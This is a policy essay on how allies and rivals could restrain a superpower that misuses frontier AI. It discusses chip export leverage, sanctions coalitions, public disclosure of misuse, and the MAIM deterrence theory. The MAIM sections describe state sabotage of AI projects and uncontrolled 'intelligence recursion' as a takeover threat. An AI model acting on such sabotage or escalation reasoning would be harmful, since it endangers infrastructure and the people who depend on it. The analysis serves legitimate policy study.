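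Japan has already tested its control over chemicals used in chipmaking. In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour, it tightened the licensing of three chemicals that Korean chipmakers bought mainly from Japanese suppliers. The Korean factories kept running. The restrictions gave their owners a reason to depend less on Japan, and they found other sellers and bought more at home. Japan eased the restrictions in 2023.

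Washington's main legal tool is the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology, even if they never enter the United States. In 2020 the US government used it to stop TSMC making chips for China's Huawei. The rule can forbid a sale, but it cannot force ASML or TSMC to supply America. To force them, Washington would have to withhold something they need. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Washington could also attach conditions to exports of advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, or use its legal powers over semiconductor imports. Japan is exposed to export conditions because its national AI project, Noetra, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

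The suppliers have already used much of their leverage against China. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine there, and in 2023 both the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of older equipment under American pressure. Pape would call this a strategic embargo, which slows an adversary's military progress and offers no reward for better conduct. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* reported that in late 2025 Beijing was also telling its largest technology companies not to buy Nvidia's AI processors. Threatening to withhold chips has less effect on a government that is trying to do without them.

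### How much a cutoff would slow the host

Suppose the host's stock of computing power would normally grow g-fold each year, and all new supply stops. After t years it has this share of what it would have had:

share = 1 ÷ g^t

If the stock would have tripled each year, the host has 58% of its planned computing power after six months and 33% after a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on 29 October 2026 that growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

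That is the growth of sales, which has to be converted into growth of the stock. If the stock tripled in 2025, two-thirds of it arrived that year. Sales 2.5 times as high in 2026 would add 1.67 times the stock at the end of 2025, making the total about 2.7 times as large. At the same rate of sales growth, the stock would grow about 2.6-fold in 2027, and its annual growth would then settle towards 2.5-fold. A figure of 2.5 is therefore a reasonable current estimate of the stock's annual growth, though a leading company may grow faster. OpenAI's computing power, for example, has been growing around fourfold a year.

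| Assumption | Share of planned stock after 6 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold growth, all supply stops | 50% | 25% |
| Threefold growth, all supply stops | 58% | 33% |
| 2.5-fold growth, all supply stops | 63% | 40% |
| 2.5-fold growth, with three months of chips already on the way | 80% | 50% |
| 2.5-fold growth, with 30% of new supply continuing | 74% | 58% |

The last two rows are more realistic than a complete stop. American companies would probably have some chips in warehouses or in transit, and Micron's memory and TSMC's Arizona factory would allow some production to continue.

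Even a complete cutoff would leave the existing chips running. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world's stock in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 processors. At the growth rate above, the stock would reach about 40 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI found that the five largest cloud companies owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025.

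Barnett notes that a frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train but only a small cluster to run. An American agency that already had a strong model could therefore keep using it to watch citizens or break into foreign networks after a chip cutoff. The cutoff would delay the next model, which might still be a serious threat to Washington because a year's delay could let China catch up. But it would not immediately help the victims of the present misuse. The successful sanctions that Hufbauer studied took 4.4 years on average, which is a long time in AI development.

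### China's rare-earth controls

China showed in October 2025 that control of a chokepoint could influence the US government. Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, weapons and chipmaking equipment. China mines about 69% of the world's supply and has 85% of the processing capacity, according to Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar*. In April 2025, after President Trump announced his global tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals. In May, Ford shut a factory in Chicago for a week because it could not get enough magnets.

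On 29 September the US government extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted foreign firms. China responded on 9 October with much broader controls. A foreign company would need Beijing's permission to export a product from any country if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the product's value. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* adds that China would not license exports to military users. Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software.

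Three weeks later Trump met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and both sides made concessions. Washington put off its ownership rule for a year and agreed to cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%. Beijing suspended the October controls for a year and dropped a 24% tariff on American goods. It separately eased the stricter licensing of gallium, germanium and similar materials for American buyers, as Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) explains. Beijing kept the April licences, and Trump said that Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips would remain off limits to China.

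China had therefore won the delay of a security rule and a lower tariff, mostly by threatening controls that it soon suspended. Part of that gain only restored the situation of late September. The truce has also been fragile. On 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. It later extended a separate pause on its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, who points out that the ban on sales for American military use is still in effect. The same week, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China.

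Several features of the case would be hard for a middle power to copy. China controlled the supply alone, so it needed no partners. It objected to a published rule, so it had nothing to prove, and Washington could satisfy it by postponing the rule. China also has a large economy and does not rely on American troops. Knowledge of secret AI capabilities played no visible part.

American officials have since urged other countries to reduce their reliance on Chinese minerals. Stanford FSI's researchers expect this reaction when a country uses its leverage, but China has not lost its position in a year. Mines and processing plants take a long time to build, and a new supplier of the most advanced lithography machines would probably take much longer to establish.

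### A coalition with escalating penalties

Middle powers could pool their leverage. A published proposal describes a binding agreement among them, although its purpose is to stop any country from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Members would ban exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of those countries' AI services. If an outsider crossed agreed limits on AI research, members would jointly tighten these controls, then add targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Members would agree on the penalty for crossing each limit in advance.

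The agreement would take effect only once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then, a government could join without having to impose sanctions that were too weak to work. This is a sensible way to keep governments from waiting for each other, but the threshold is high. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia together have roughly 30% of the world's output but only about a tenth of its people. They would need India or several other populous countries, which have less control over chip production and less reason to quarrel with Washington.

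The proposal would need to change to deal with host-state misuse. Foreign governments might detect a huge new data centre, but they would find it much harder to prove misuse of an existing model. A fixed penalty works only if members can agree that someone has crossed the limit. Publicly cutting off foreign users would be a workable limit, as would a confirmed cyberattack if members could establish who had ordered it.

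The evidence on coalitions is mixed. Morgan and colleagues found that, on their strict definition of success, sanctions worked 51% of the time when several countries imposed them and 31% of the time when one country acted alone. Hufbauer warns that governments often weaken their measures to win a partner's agreement, and that large coalitions are hard to hold together. He also advises governments to impose their strongest sanctions immediately, because gradual ones let the target adapt and rally its public. An escalating scale is more predictable but loses some of that force. Its drafters accept that even complete economic isolation might not stop a superpower that thought superintelligence was close.

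MIRI, the research institute where Barnett works, argues that an agreement against superintelligence could succeed without every country if its members controlled advanced chips, factories and cloud services. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty includes sanctions and asset restrictions. The argument is much stronger if the United States is a member, because American companies design most of the chips and own most of the cloud services. A coalition against Washington would control only some of these resources.

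### Trading chips for access

A smaller bargain might be easier to keep. The Forethought newsletter essay suggests that countries in the chip supply chain continue to supply the United States in exchange for guaranteed access to its frontier models. Their companies would buy access on the same terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get access comparable to that of the American military. If Washington broke the deal, these countries would threaten to sell their chips and equipment to China instead. The essay acknowledges that this is far outside what politicians would now consider.

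The bargain avoids the problem of proof because both sides can tell whether models and chips are still arriving. If deliveries stop, either side can resume them when the other does. A supplier might still need testers to check that it was getting the strongest commercial model, and it could not tell whether Washington was keeping a better one for itself.

The threat to turn to China is the weakest part. Taiwan could hardly strengthen the government that claims its territory, and Japan and South Korea would be helping a neighbour they fear. Selling to China might also violate America's foreign direct product rule. China's models would have to be good enough to replace American ones, and Beijing could later withdraw them too. A threat to slow shipments to America would be more believable because the suppliers would not have to change sides.

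Timing is another difficulty. The essay warns that once the United States had superintelligence, it might no longer need foreign chips and could abandon the bargain. The essay proposes a "kill switch" that would let allies disable or destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew their access. An American government is unlikely to accept that while it still has other ways to get chips. The same problem exists on a smaller scale without superintelligence, because a host with millions of installed processors can break its promise and keep using them.

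The trade would also do little to constrain other forms of misuse, because a supplier that received excellent access would have less reason to object if Washington used AI against a third country or against Americans.

### Retaliation and separate deals

China, the other host state, has retaliated against the Netherlands. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports of chips that Nexperia finished at its Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned of shortages. The chips were simple and cheap, but losing them was enough to threaten car production. The Dutch minister suspended his order in November.

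Washington would have reasons to avoid an all-out fight over chip supplies. If it withheld the light sources for ASML's machines, it would also slow TSMC's expansion and therefore Nvidia's. Brookings argues that this mutual dependence should encourage restraint, and that middle powers should not use their positions to apply pressure because that would invite a confrontation. Governments can take that advice and still benefit, since American officials know how much a rupture would hurt the United States even if nobody threatens one. But an unspoken threat is unlikely to stop a misuse that Washington considers important.

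Separate deals with coalition members would hurt the United States less than a supply war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ending the misuse is worth 20 to each member and that each loses 5 by taking part in sanctions. One member believes the campaign has a 70% chance of success if it stays and 30% if it leaves. Staying is worth 0.7 × 20 − 5 = 9, and leaving is worth 0.3 × 20 = 6, so it stays. If the United States offers it anything worth more than 3, such as early access to a new model, it does better by leaving. The remaining members then face worse odds, and a smaller offer may be enough for the next one. Each offer needs to cover only the difference between staying and leaving, which can be far smaller than what the member would gain if the campaign succeeded.

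The coalition proposal would impose heavy penalties on members that leave. These would deter a government only if it feared them more than losing American protection, which seems doubtful for Japan or South Korea. Forming an independent group of AI suppliers would be much less hostile than imposing sanctions, but Stanford FSI's researchers expect that Washington might use bilateral deals to block even that.

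Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI. Under the draft, a country could not belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The immediate target was an AI organisation launched by China, but the wording could also cover a club of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

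Private offers are especially hard for a coalition to resist, because each member has to guess what the others have been offered. Members could promise to tell each other about any American offer, which would at least give the rest some warning before one left. But this promise would be hard to enforce, and a government seeking better access to a frontier model might have good reason to keep its negotiations secret.

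## Public exposure

A foreign government that cannot hold a coalition together can still publish what it knows. Publication requires few resources and no partners, and it is hard to reverse. But it restrains the host state only if some readers have power over the host government or its suppliers and choose to use that power.

### Who could act on a disclosure

The host's own voters, legislators and courts are usually the most valuable audience. Canadian Lawyer quotes Kenneth Roth, who led Human Rights Watch for almost three decades, as saying that the best public to reach is the one where the abuse is happening, and that publics elsewhere are useful if their governments have a say over aid or trade.

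Each part of the domestic audience needs different information. Voters need to know about something that affects them. Few would change their vote because an agency has a model that is good at matching faces, but more might if the agency had used it on people at an opposition rally. Legislators need enough detail to demand a particular document or cut a particular budget. Courts need an identifiable victim. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and campaigners who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their messages. Edward Snowden's leaks later that year gave other plaintiffs better evidence. A foreign institute's test results would not be enough for an American court because they would not show that the government had used the model against anyone in particular.

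Other governments need to know whether they are at risk and to have evidence they can repeat to their own parliaments. They can then protest, withhold cooperation, join sanctions or repair their networks. Publication also makes the facts common knowledge.

AI companies and their employees often do not know what a government customer does with their models. In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The reporters gave Microsoft, which said it does not look at its customers' content, information about how its own product was being used. Microsoft began a review and, seven weeks after the report, cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

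If a company withdraws from a government project, another may take over the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract expire, and other contractors took over. Google has since agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon itself. Withdrawal might be more disruptive now, because few companies can build the strongest models. But the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that a host state can severely penalise a company for refusing.

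### What studies of public criticism have found

Most of the statistical evidence comes from human rights, where campaigners call public criticism "naming and shaming". Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) covers 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She scored each country from 0 to 3 each year according to how many of three sources had criticised it: press releases and reports by Amnesty International, articles in Newsweek and The Economist, and resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then examined later levels of political terror, such as torture and killings, on a scale from 0 to 8, and of the denial of political rights, such as free elections, on a scale from 0 to 6. She controlled for past repression, wealth, population, war, democracy and treaty membership.

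Criticism was not followed by less terror. In the main results, terror rose slightly after more coverage by Amnesty, and the estimates for the other sources were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Five years after the criticism, terror was about 0.2 points higher on the 0 to 8 scale, a small but statistically detectable increase. Political rights often improved, though that result was uncertain in the main calculations and clearer in some later tests. Democracies responded no better than other governments.

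Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. Some leaders can pass a law more easily than they can control their police or armed groups. Others make an easy concession and use violence to cancel its effect. In the 1990s Nigeria's military ruler, Sani Abacha, answered foreign criticism by holding local elections, but his forces kept voters from the polls. She warns that the statistics cannot establish cause, because the governments might have behaved even worse without the criticism.

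Other research is more encouraging. Franklin's *Shame on You* (2008) examined 873 protests and other challenges to governments in seven Latin American countries between 1981 and 1995 and found that governments reduced repression after human rights criticism. Snyder (2019), reviewing the field, calls the findings mixed and the causes hard to sort out.

The strongest evidence for publicity comes from regular ratings. Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual report on what other countries do about human trafficking. The report rates countries from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst), with a watch list just above Tier 3 since 2004. *Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) estimated how quickly countries criminalised all forms of trafficking between 2000 and 2011. In any given year, a country in the report was 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to do so as a country outside it. The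 table breaks this down by rating.

| Rating | Likelihood of passing a law in a given year, compared with an unrated country |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

By the third year after a country first fell to the watch list or below, its likelihood of passing a law had roughly doubled. American aid had little effect by itself. Kelley and Simmons found little sign that the United States had simply criticised countries that were about to act anyway, since countries with bad ratings tended to be more corrupt and less free. They do not claim to have proved causation.

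These results transfer only partly to AI. Both studies suggest that publicity changes governments' written rules more readily than their agents' conduct, because passing a law is much easier than enforcing it. Embarrassing test results might lead Congress to pass a rule on AI surveillance without stopping the surveillance. The world's most powerful government also backs the trafficking report, and ratings could affect a country's aid. Kelley and Simmons write that ratings draw on the publisher's credibility and "do not create power out of thin air". A British rating of how the American government uses AI would have to rely on AISI's reputation, because Britain has no comparable aid to withhold.

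### Friends and rivals

A host's reaction also depends on who criticises it. Terman, in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), argues that friends and allies are the most effective critics but are reluctant to speak, while rivals speak readily and often provoke defiance. She explains in Public Seminar that a state risks little by criticising a rival because it has no friendship to lose. For the same reason, the criticised state gains little by giving way, and it can dismiss the accusation as an attempt to damage it.

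She tests this with data from many countries, survey experiments and a study of criticism aimed at Iran. According to Inside Story, some of the data come from the UN's universal periodic review, in which governments comment on each other's human rights records. Governments were gentler with their strategic partners, but those partners accepted their recommendations more often than nearly identical ones from other states.

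A government can respond to criticism by complying, deflecting or defying. Terman's example of partial compliance is Saudi Arabia, which released some political prisoners after American criticism over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, according to Aloisi's 2024 review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming*. China deflected American accusations about its treatment of Uighurs by pointing to America's own record on minorities. In Uganda, foreign condemnation and suspended aid turned a bill against homosexuality into a symbol of independence, and parliament passed it unanimously.

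In AI, this pattern means that criticism from an ally like Britain would be the most likely to influence Washington, but Britain would have much to lose by offering it. Beijing would readily publish evidence of American misuse, and many Americans would ignore it for that reason. American criticism of China would probably be no more effective. But allies' criticism may work partly because they have leverage. Inside Story notes that leaders are more sensitive to criticism from partners who might cut off aid or impose sanctions. Few allies could credibly threaten the United States with either.

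Most governments also resent foreign criticism, and a president could present British findings as interference by a country jealous of America's lead. Britain could reduce this risk by giving its evidence to an American legislator or newspaper, which would let Americans make the accusation.

### When publicity weakens a rule

Even a true accusation that everyone believes can do harm. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), describe two ways in which publicizing a violation may lead other governments to break the same rule. Those governments may learn that violations are common and conclude that joining in will do little damage to their reputations. Or they may see the violation as a threat and arm themselves against it.

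Carnegie and Carson model a government that wants to protect a rule and discovers that another state has broken it. In their model, the government should publicise the violation unless the violator would carry on anyway and other states would copy it. They tested this on nuclear weapons, using declassified American documents, and found that US leaders hid what they knew about another country's programme when they thought it was irreversible and would lead other countries to start their own.

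Suppose, as a simplification, that publication has a 30% chance of making the violator stop, and that if it fails, one more government will break the rule. On average, publication then ends 0.3 violations and causes 0.7 new ones. If the chance of stopping the violator rose to 60%, it would end 0.6 and cause 0.4. The publisher has to estimate in advance both the chance of success and how many governments would break the rule after a failure, and the previous sections suggest that the chance of stopping the United States or China is often low.

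The danger of publicising misuse depends on its type. If an American agency used a frontier model to break into foreign power grids, publication might persuade other governments to build similar programmes in self-defence. Spying on its own citizens would threaten those governments much less. Publication also does little to lower governments' trust when they already assume others break the rules, as many do about cyber espionage. It could do more damage to a new rule that most governments still believe others respect, and any rules on the use of frontier AI will be new.

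Staying silent also has a drawback. If governments know that violations sometimes go unreported, they cannot take the absence of a report as reassurance. Carnegie and Carson suggest that a monitor with less discretion over what it reports, such as an international organisation, might reduce this problem, but an AI testing institute that answers to a prime minister has wide discretion.

### The warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine

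In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the American and British governments published intelligence about its plans. American officials briefed NATO allies in November 2021. On 3 December The Washington Post reported, citing an American intelligence document, that Russia was planning an offensive early in 2022 with up to 175,000 troops. In January the American government accused Russia of preparing to stage an incident as a pretext, and the British government named a Ukrainian politician whom it said Russia was considering as leader of a puppet government. In early February American officials described a Russian plan to fake a video of a Ukrainian attack, using actors and corpses.

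The political scientists Ofek Riemer and Daniel Sobelman use the term "coercive disclosure" for publishing intelligence to pressure an adversary. Disclosure removes the adversary's deniability, shows that it is being watched, and invites third parties to react. The disclosures before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine failed as coercion, since President Putin did not call off the invasion. He may have thought the gain outweighed any penalty, or doubted that the penalty would be severe. The disclosures may have complicated his plans for a pretext, but nobody outside Moscow can say whether they delayed the invasion.

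Many officials and analysts credit the disclosures with a different success, helping allies respond together. Germany stopped the approval of the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline two days before the full invasion. Within a week of the invasion, the EU, the United States, Britain and others had agreed to freeze much of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves. Governments had used the winter to discuss sanctions, and few people in Europe accepted Russia's claims of provocation. However, an invasion on that scale would have shocked Europe even without the disclosures, so they deserve only part of the credit.

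Even close allies had doubted the warnings. French and German officials saw the same troops but thought a full invasion unlikely, partly because it looked so damaging to Russia. Allies also remembered the false American and British claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. The invasion eventually proved the warnings right.

The Russian build-up was already almost certain to be discovered, because anyone could buy satellite pictures of it. The disclosures were about Russia's intentions, and they made a joint response more likely and brought it forward. A government that published evidence of AI misuse would rarely have such outside confirmation. Commercial satellites cannot photograph what a model is doing on a classified server, and there may be no later event that proves the sceptics wrong, as the invasion did, so allies who disbelieved the first report could go on disbelieving it.

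### The CIA's prisons in Europe

The exposure of the CIA's secret prisons is closer to the case of an ally that knows damaging secrets. After the attacks of September 2001, the agency held suspected terrorists in several countries, out of reach of American courts, and tortured some of them. On 2 November 2005, The Washington Post reported that some of the prisons had been in eastern European democracies. The newspaper left out the countries' names at the request of senior American officials. Within days, Human Rights Watch pointed to Poland and Romania, partly based on flight records.

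Some allied governments already knew a good deal about the programme. A few leaders and intelligence chiefs had agreed to house the prisons in their countries, and the CIA had given their services money. Other European governments had let the agency's aircraft use their airspace and airports. Some intelligence services had supplied questions for prisoners in American custody. Very few people in any of these countries knew the whole story. Those who knew part of it had reasons to keep quiet because they had helped, and their private knowledge did not stop the programme.

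The Post's story informed people who had not taken part in the CIA's programme. According to the US Senate intelligence committee's 2014 report, the government of one country with a CIA prison responded to the story by giving the agency hours to close it, and the CIA moved the remaining prisoners out. The Council of Europe, which oversees human rights across the continent, opened an inquiry, and its investigator concluded in June 2006 that 14 European countries had colluded in the CIA's operations. The European Parliament held its own inquiry. That September, President Bush acknowledged the programme and said that 14 prisoners had been moved to the military prison at Guantánamo Bay.

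Exposure was only one cause of that decision. In June the US Supreme Court had ruled that the Geneva Conventions protected detainees in the conflict with al-Qaeda, and the ruling put CIA interrogators at legal risk. In December 2005 Congress had also banned cruel treatment of prisoners, in a measure the Senate had first approved before the Post's story.

Much of the programme continued after it was exposed. A CIA prison in Lithuania stayed open until 2006, and journalists did not identify the country until 2009. Bush defended the programme when he acknowledged it, and the agency held at least two more prisoners before President Obama ended the programme in January 2009. European governments did not impose sanctions on the United States or break off intelligence cooperation. Exposure had its quickest effect on an allied government that feared its own public, and it mainly ended that country's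 participation rather than the programme as a whole.

Allies could be implicated in AI misuse in the same way. If Britain had supplied years of intercepted messages to an American system that turned out to be used to monitor American journalists, British ministers could not expose the system without revealing their own contribution. An official or reporter who had no part in the decision to share the messages would be more likely than a minister to speak.

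### Publishing what an ally knows about AI

A government that publicises AI misuse it learned of through a spy risks exposing the spy. Details such as a programme's name, its targets and the computing power it uses may make the accusation convincing because so few people could have known them, but for the same reason they help the host find whoever passed them on. Leaving them out protects the source but weakens the accusation. In February 2022 a reporter pressed a State Department spokesman for proof of the planned fake video, and the spokesman could offer only the government's own statement.

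Test results pose a similar problem. An institute that has used a model to break into a realistic network cannot publish every step without teaching attackers how to do it, so outsiders have to trust its summary. The problem is smaller than it is for a spy's claims, because AISI has a good record and later tests by others can sometimes confirm its results.

Publishing a capability finding can also please the host. AISI's announcement that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest cyber range was a warning, but OpenAI's customers could read it as praise, and so could American officials who want rivals to know how far ahead the United States is. Such a finding also reveals no misuse. To embarrass the host, a publication has to describe conduct, such as a broken promise, an illegal use or an attack. An institute with only test results can at least emphasise who is exposed, for example by reporting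 that a model can break into the kind of network that most hospitals use.

The biggest drawback of publication for an ally may be losing access to models, as AISI temporarily did in September 2026. Suppose an ally learns of misuse, and ending it is worth 50 to the ally. If publication has a 20% chance of ending the misuse, it is worth 10. The host would respond by cutting off the ally's access to its models, which is worth 15, so the ally stays silent. If publication had a 40% chance of success, it would be worth 20, and the ally would publish.

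On the same numbers, a host that wants an ally to stay quiet would do better to let it keep some access and make clear that it could lose what remains. If the host cuts off all access, the ally has none left to protect, and publishing for a gain of 10 becomes worthwhile. The numbers are invented, and ending access would have some downside for the host too.

Several institutes could weaken this hold by publishing together, since the host would then have to punish all of them. Governments could also have the testing institute publish only technical results and leave evidence of misuse to a parliamentary committee or a newspaper. Washington might still blame the institute, especially if only its staff could have known the facts.

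### Threatening to publish

The prospect of publication may constrain a government more than publication itself. Kelley and Simmons note that officials may change a policy because they expect bad publicity. As with sanctions, studies that look only at cases where criticism became public will therefore miss some successes.

The host has to believe that the ally would publish. In the earlier example, the host gained 40 from misuse. If it would lose 60 from exposure, the threat works only if the host thinks the chance of publication is above two-thirds. An ally that would lose 15 by publishing and gain 10 is probably bluffing, and the host can work that out. Once the ally publishes, it can no longer use the threat, so the host also needs some reason to think that stopping the misuse will keep the secret.

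Publishing on a fixed schedule can solve part of the credibility problem. If an institute reports on every major model, whether American or Chinese, by a set date, ministers do not have to decide each time whether to offend Washington, and a missing report becomes a signal. Kelley and Simmons similarly argue that when monitoring is regular and covers everyone, a government finds it harder to complain of being singled out. But a schedule works best for capability reports, because evidence of misuse usually arrives irregularly, from a leak or an intercepted message, and someone has to choose what to do with it.

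India's nuclear programme illustrates how showing a government evidence of its plans may help stop them but can also teach it to hide them better. In December 1995 American satellites saw preparations for a nuclear test in the Rajasthan desert. The New York Times published the story, and the American ambassador privately showed Indian officials a satellite photograph. India did not test, though its prime minister may have had other reasons, including the risk of sanctions to an economy that had recently been in crisis. When India prepared again in 1998, its engineers had learned something about what the Americans could see, so they worked mostly at night and hid their equipment from satellites. The tests that May surprised the American government. An intelligence agency that learned how an ally had discovered its use of AI could make similar changes, probably with less effort than hiding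 a nuclear test site.

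## What a rival power can do with the knowledge

An ally that objects to a host state's use of AI risks losing the host's protection and access to its models. A rival power has less of either to lose. China can put economic pressure on the United States, as its rare-earth controls showed, and it can consider steps that no ally would, such as sabotaging or bombing American data centres. China and Russia have nuclear weapons, so Washington would have to be careful about how it retaliated. If China were the one misusing its models, the United States would be the nuclear-armed rival with the same options.

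Rivals also respond to different evidence than allies do. Test scores reveal little about a government's intentions, so they give allies weak grounds for a protest or for sanctions. But a Chinese general who learned that an American company would soon have a system able to design far better weapons might want to act even if he thought the current president was peaceful, because the next one might not be. The fact that the company was private might not reassure him. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military writers, reacting to Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, treated a private firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

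This kind of fear might keep a host from trying to dominate other countries. It would do little to protect the host's own citizens, because Beijing would hardly risk a war to stop Washington from spying on Americans.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers will deter each other from building superintelligence alone by threatening to sabotage any attempt. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it in return.

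The argument starts with a rival, such as China, that expects to lose its independence if the United States gets superintelligence first. American promises would not reassure China, since nobody could enforce them afterwards, so it would spy on American AI projects. It would track chips, computing power, data centres and the work of leading scientists. Above all, it would look for an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people, because this could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one.

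China then has to act after it notices the recursion and before the recursion produces a system that could overpower it, a period Hendrycks expects to last months. China would begin with covert sabotage. If that failed, it would move on to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres or power supplies, and finally to attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. Starting with the mildest step gives Washington a chance to stop the recursion before China escalates.

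Ideally, the rival never has to carry out its threat of sabotage. American leaders who expect sabotage also expect the project to fail, so they have less reason to begin it. This is mostly deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that it differs from nuclear deterrence because the rival acts to prevent a danger instead of retaliating after an attack. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the saboteur can stay anonymous, since the project would fail whether or not Washington could prove who was responsible.

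To keep the arrangement stable, each government would also have to build its data centres far from cities, avoid protecting them so heavily that the other panicked, say which projects it would not tolerate, and eventually let the other check what its computers were doing. In effect, the United States and China would each agree to remain vulnerable to sabotage by the other.

### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

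Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, object that a host loses about as much by stopping its project as by having a rival wreck it. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to the host, an attempt costs 10, and sabotage would defeat four attempts in five. The expected value of trying is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, which is better than the zero the host gets by giving up, so it tries. Sabotage would deter it only if it worked more than 90% of the time, or if failure also brought a penalty greater than 12.5. These numbers are invented, but a host that expects a huge prize will accept a low chance of success.

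Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined host would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research. If it continued despite repeated sabotage, it would also reveal its aims and justify harsher measures. This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on the harsher measures for much of the deterrence.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) makes a similar criticism, arguing that sabotage could probably do no more than delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to an undamaged version. Even Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In war games that MIRI's analyst had seen, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides without stopping them. If delay is not enough to deter the host, the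 rival has to threaten punishment, which is more likely to start a war.

The rival has its own reasons to hold back. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that Washington commit itself to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state attacks its AI infrastructure. The more convincing those commitments are, the weaker a rival's threat of sabotage becomes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed state over an activity that looks harmless.

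American restraint toward China's nuclear program in the 1960s supports this doubt. In 1963 the Kennedy administration knew that China was close to having a nuclear weapon. It considered attacking the Chinese facilities and sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together, but Moscow showed no interest. Lyndon Johnson's administration later decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States held back even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq was a much weaker opponent than either host state is now.

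Another difficulty is deciding what should trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a company can hand over its research to AI systems gradually, so that no single step seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still work. Nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never defined which attacks would bring a nuclear response. MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the building of very large data centres. Foreign governments could monitor these more easily, but this earlier line would also hold back useful AI.

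In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone. If China does expect this, he thinks it 60% likely that Chinese sabotage will set back American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he thinks it 60% likely that Washington will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. The first two estimates alone give a 42% chance of such sabotage, which leaves about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to yield. These are one analyst's guesses, but Delaney is fairly sympathetic to the theory and still sees a risk of escalation.

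### What a rival can see

A rival that watches a host's AI programme can overestimate or underestimate it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American spies who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. Washington might then sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation. Or the spies might miss a new way of designing models and do nothing until too late. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a strong model trained with much less computing power than leading American models, so officials who only counted chips would have underestimated it.

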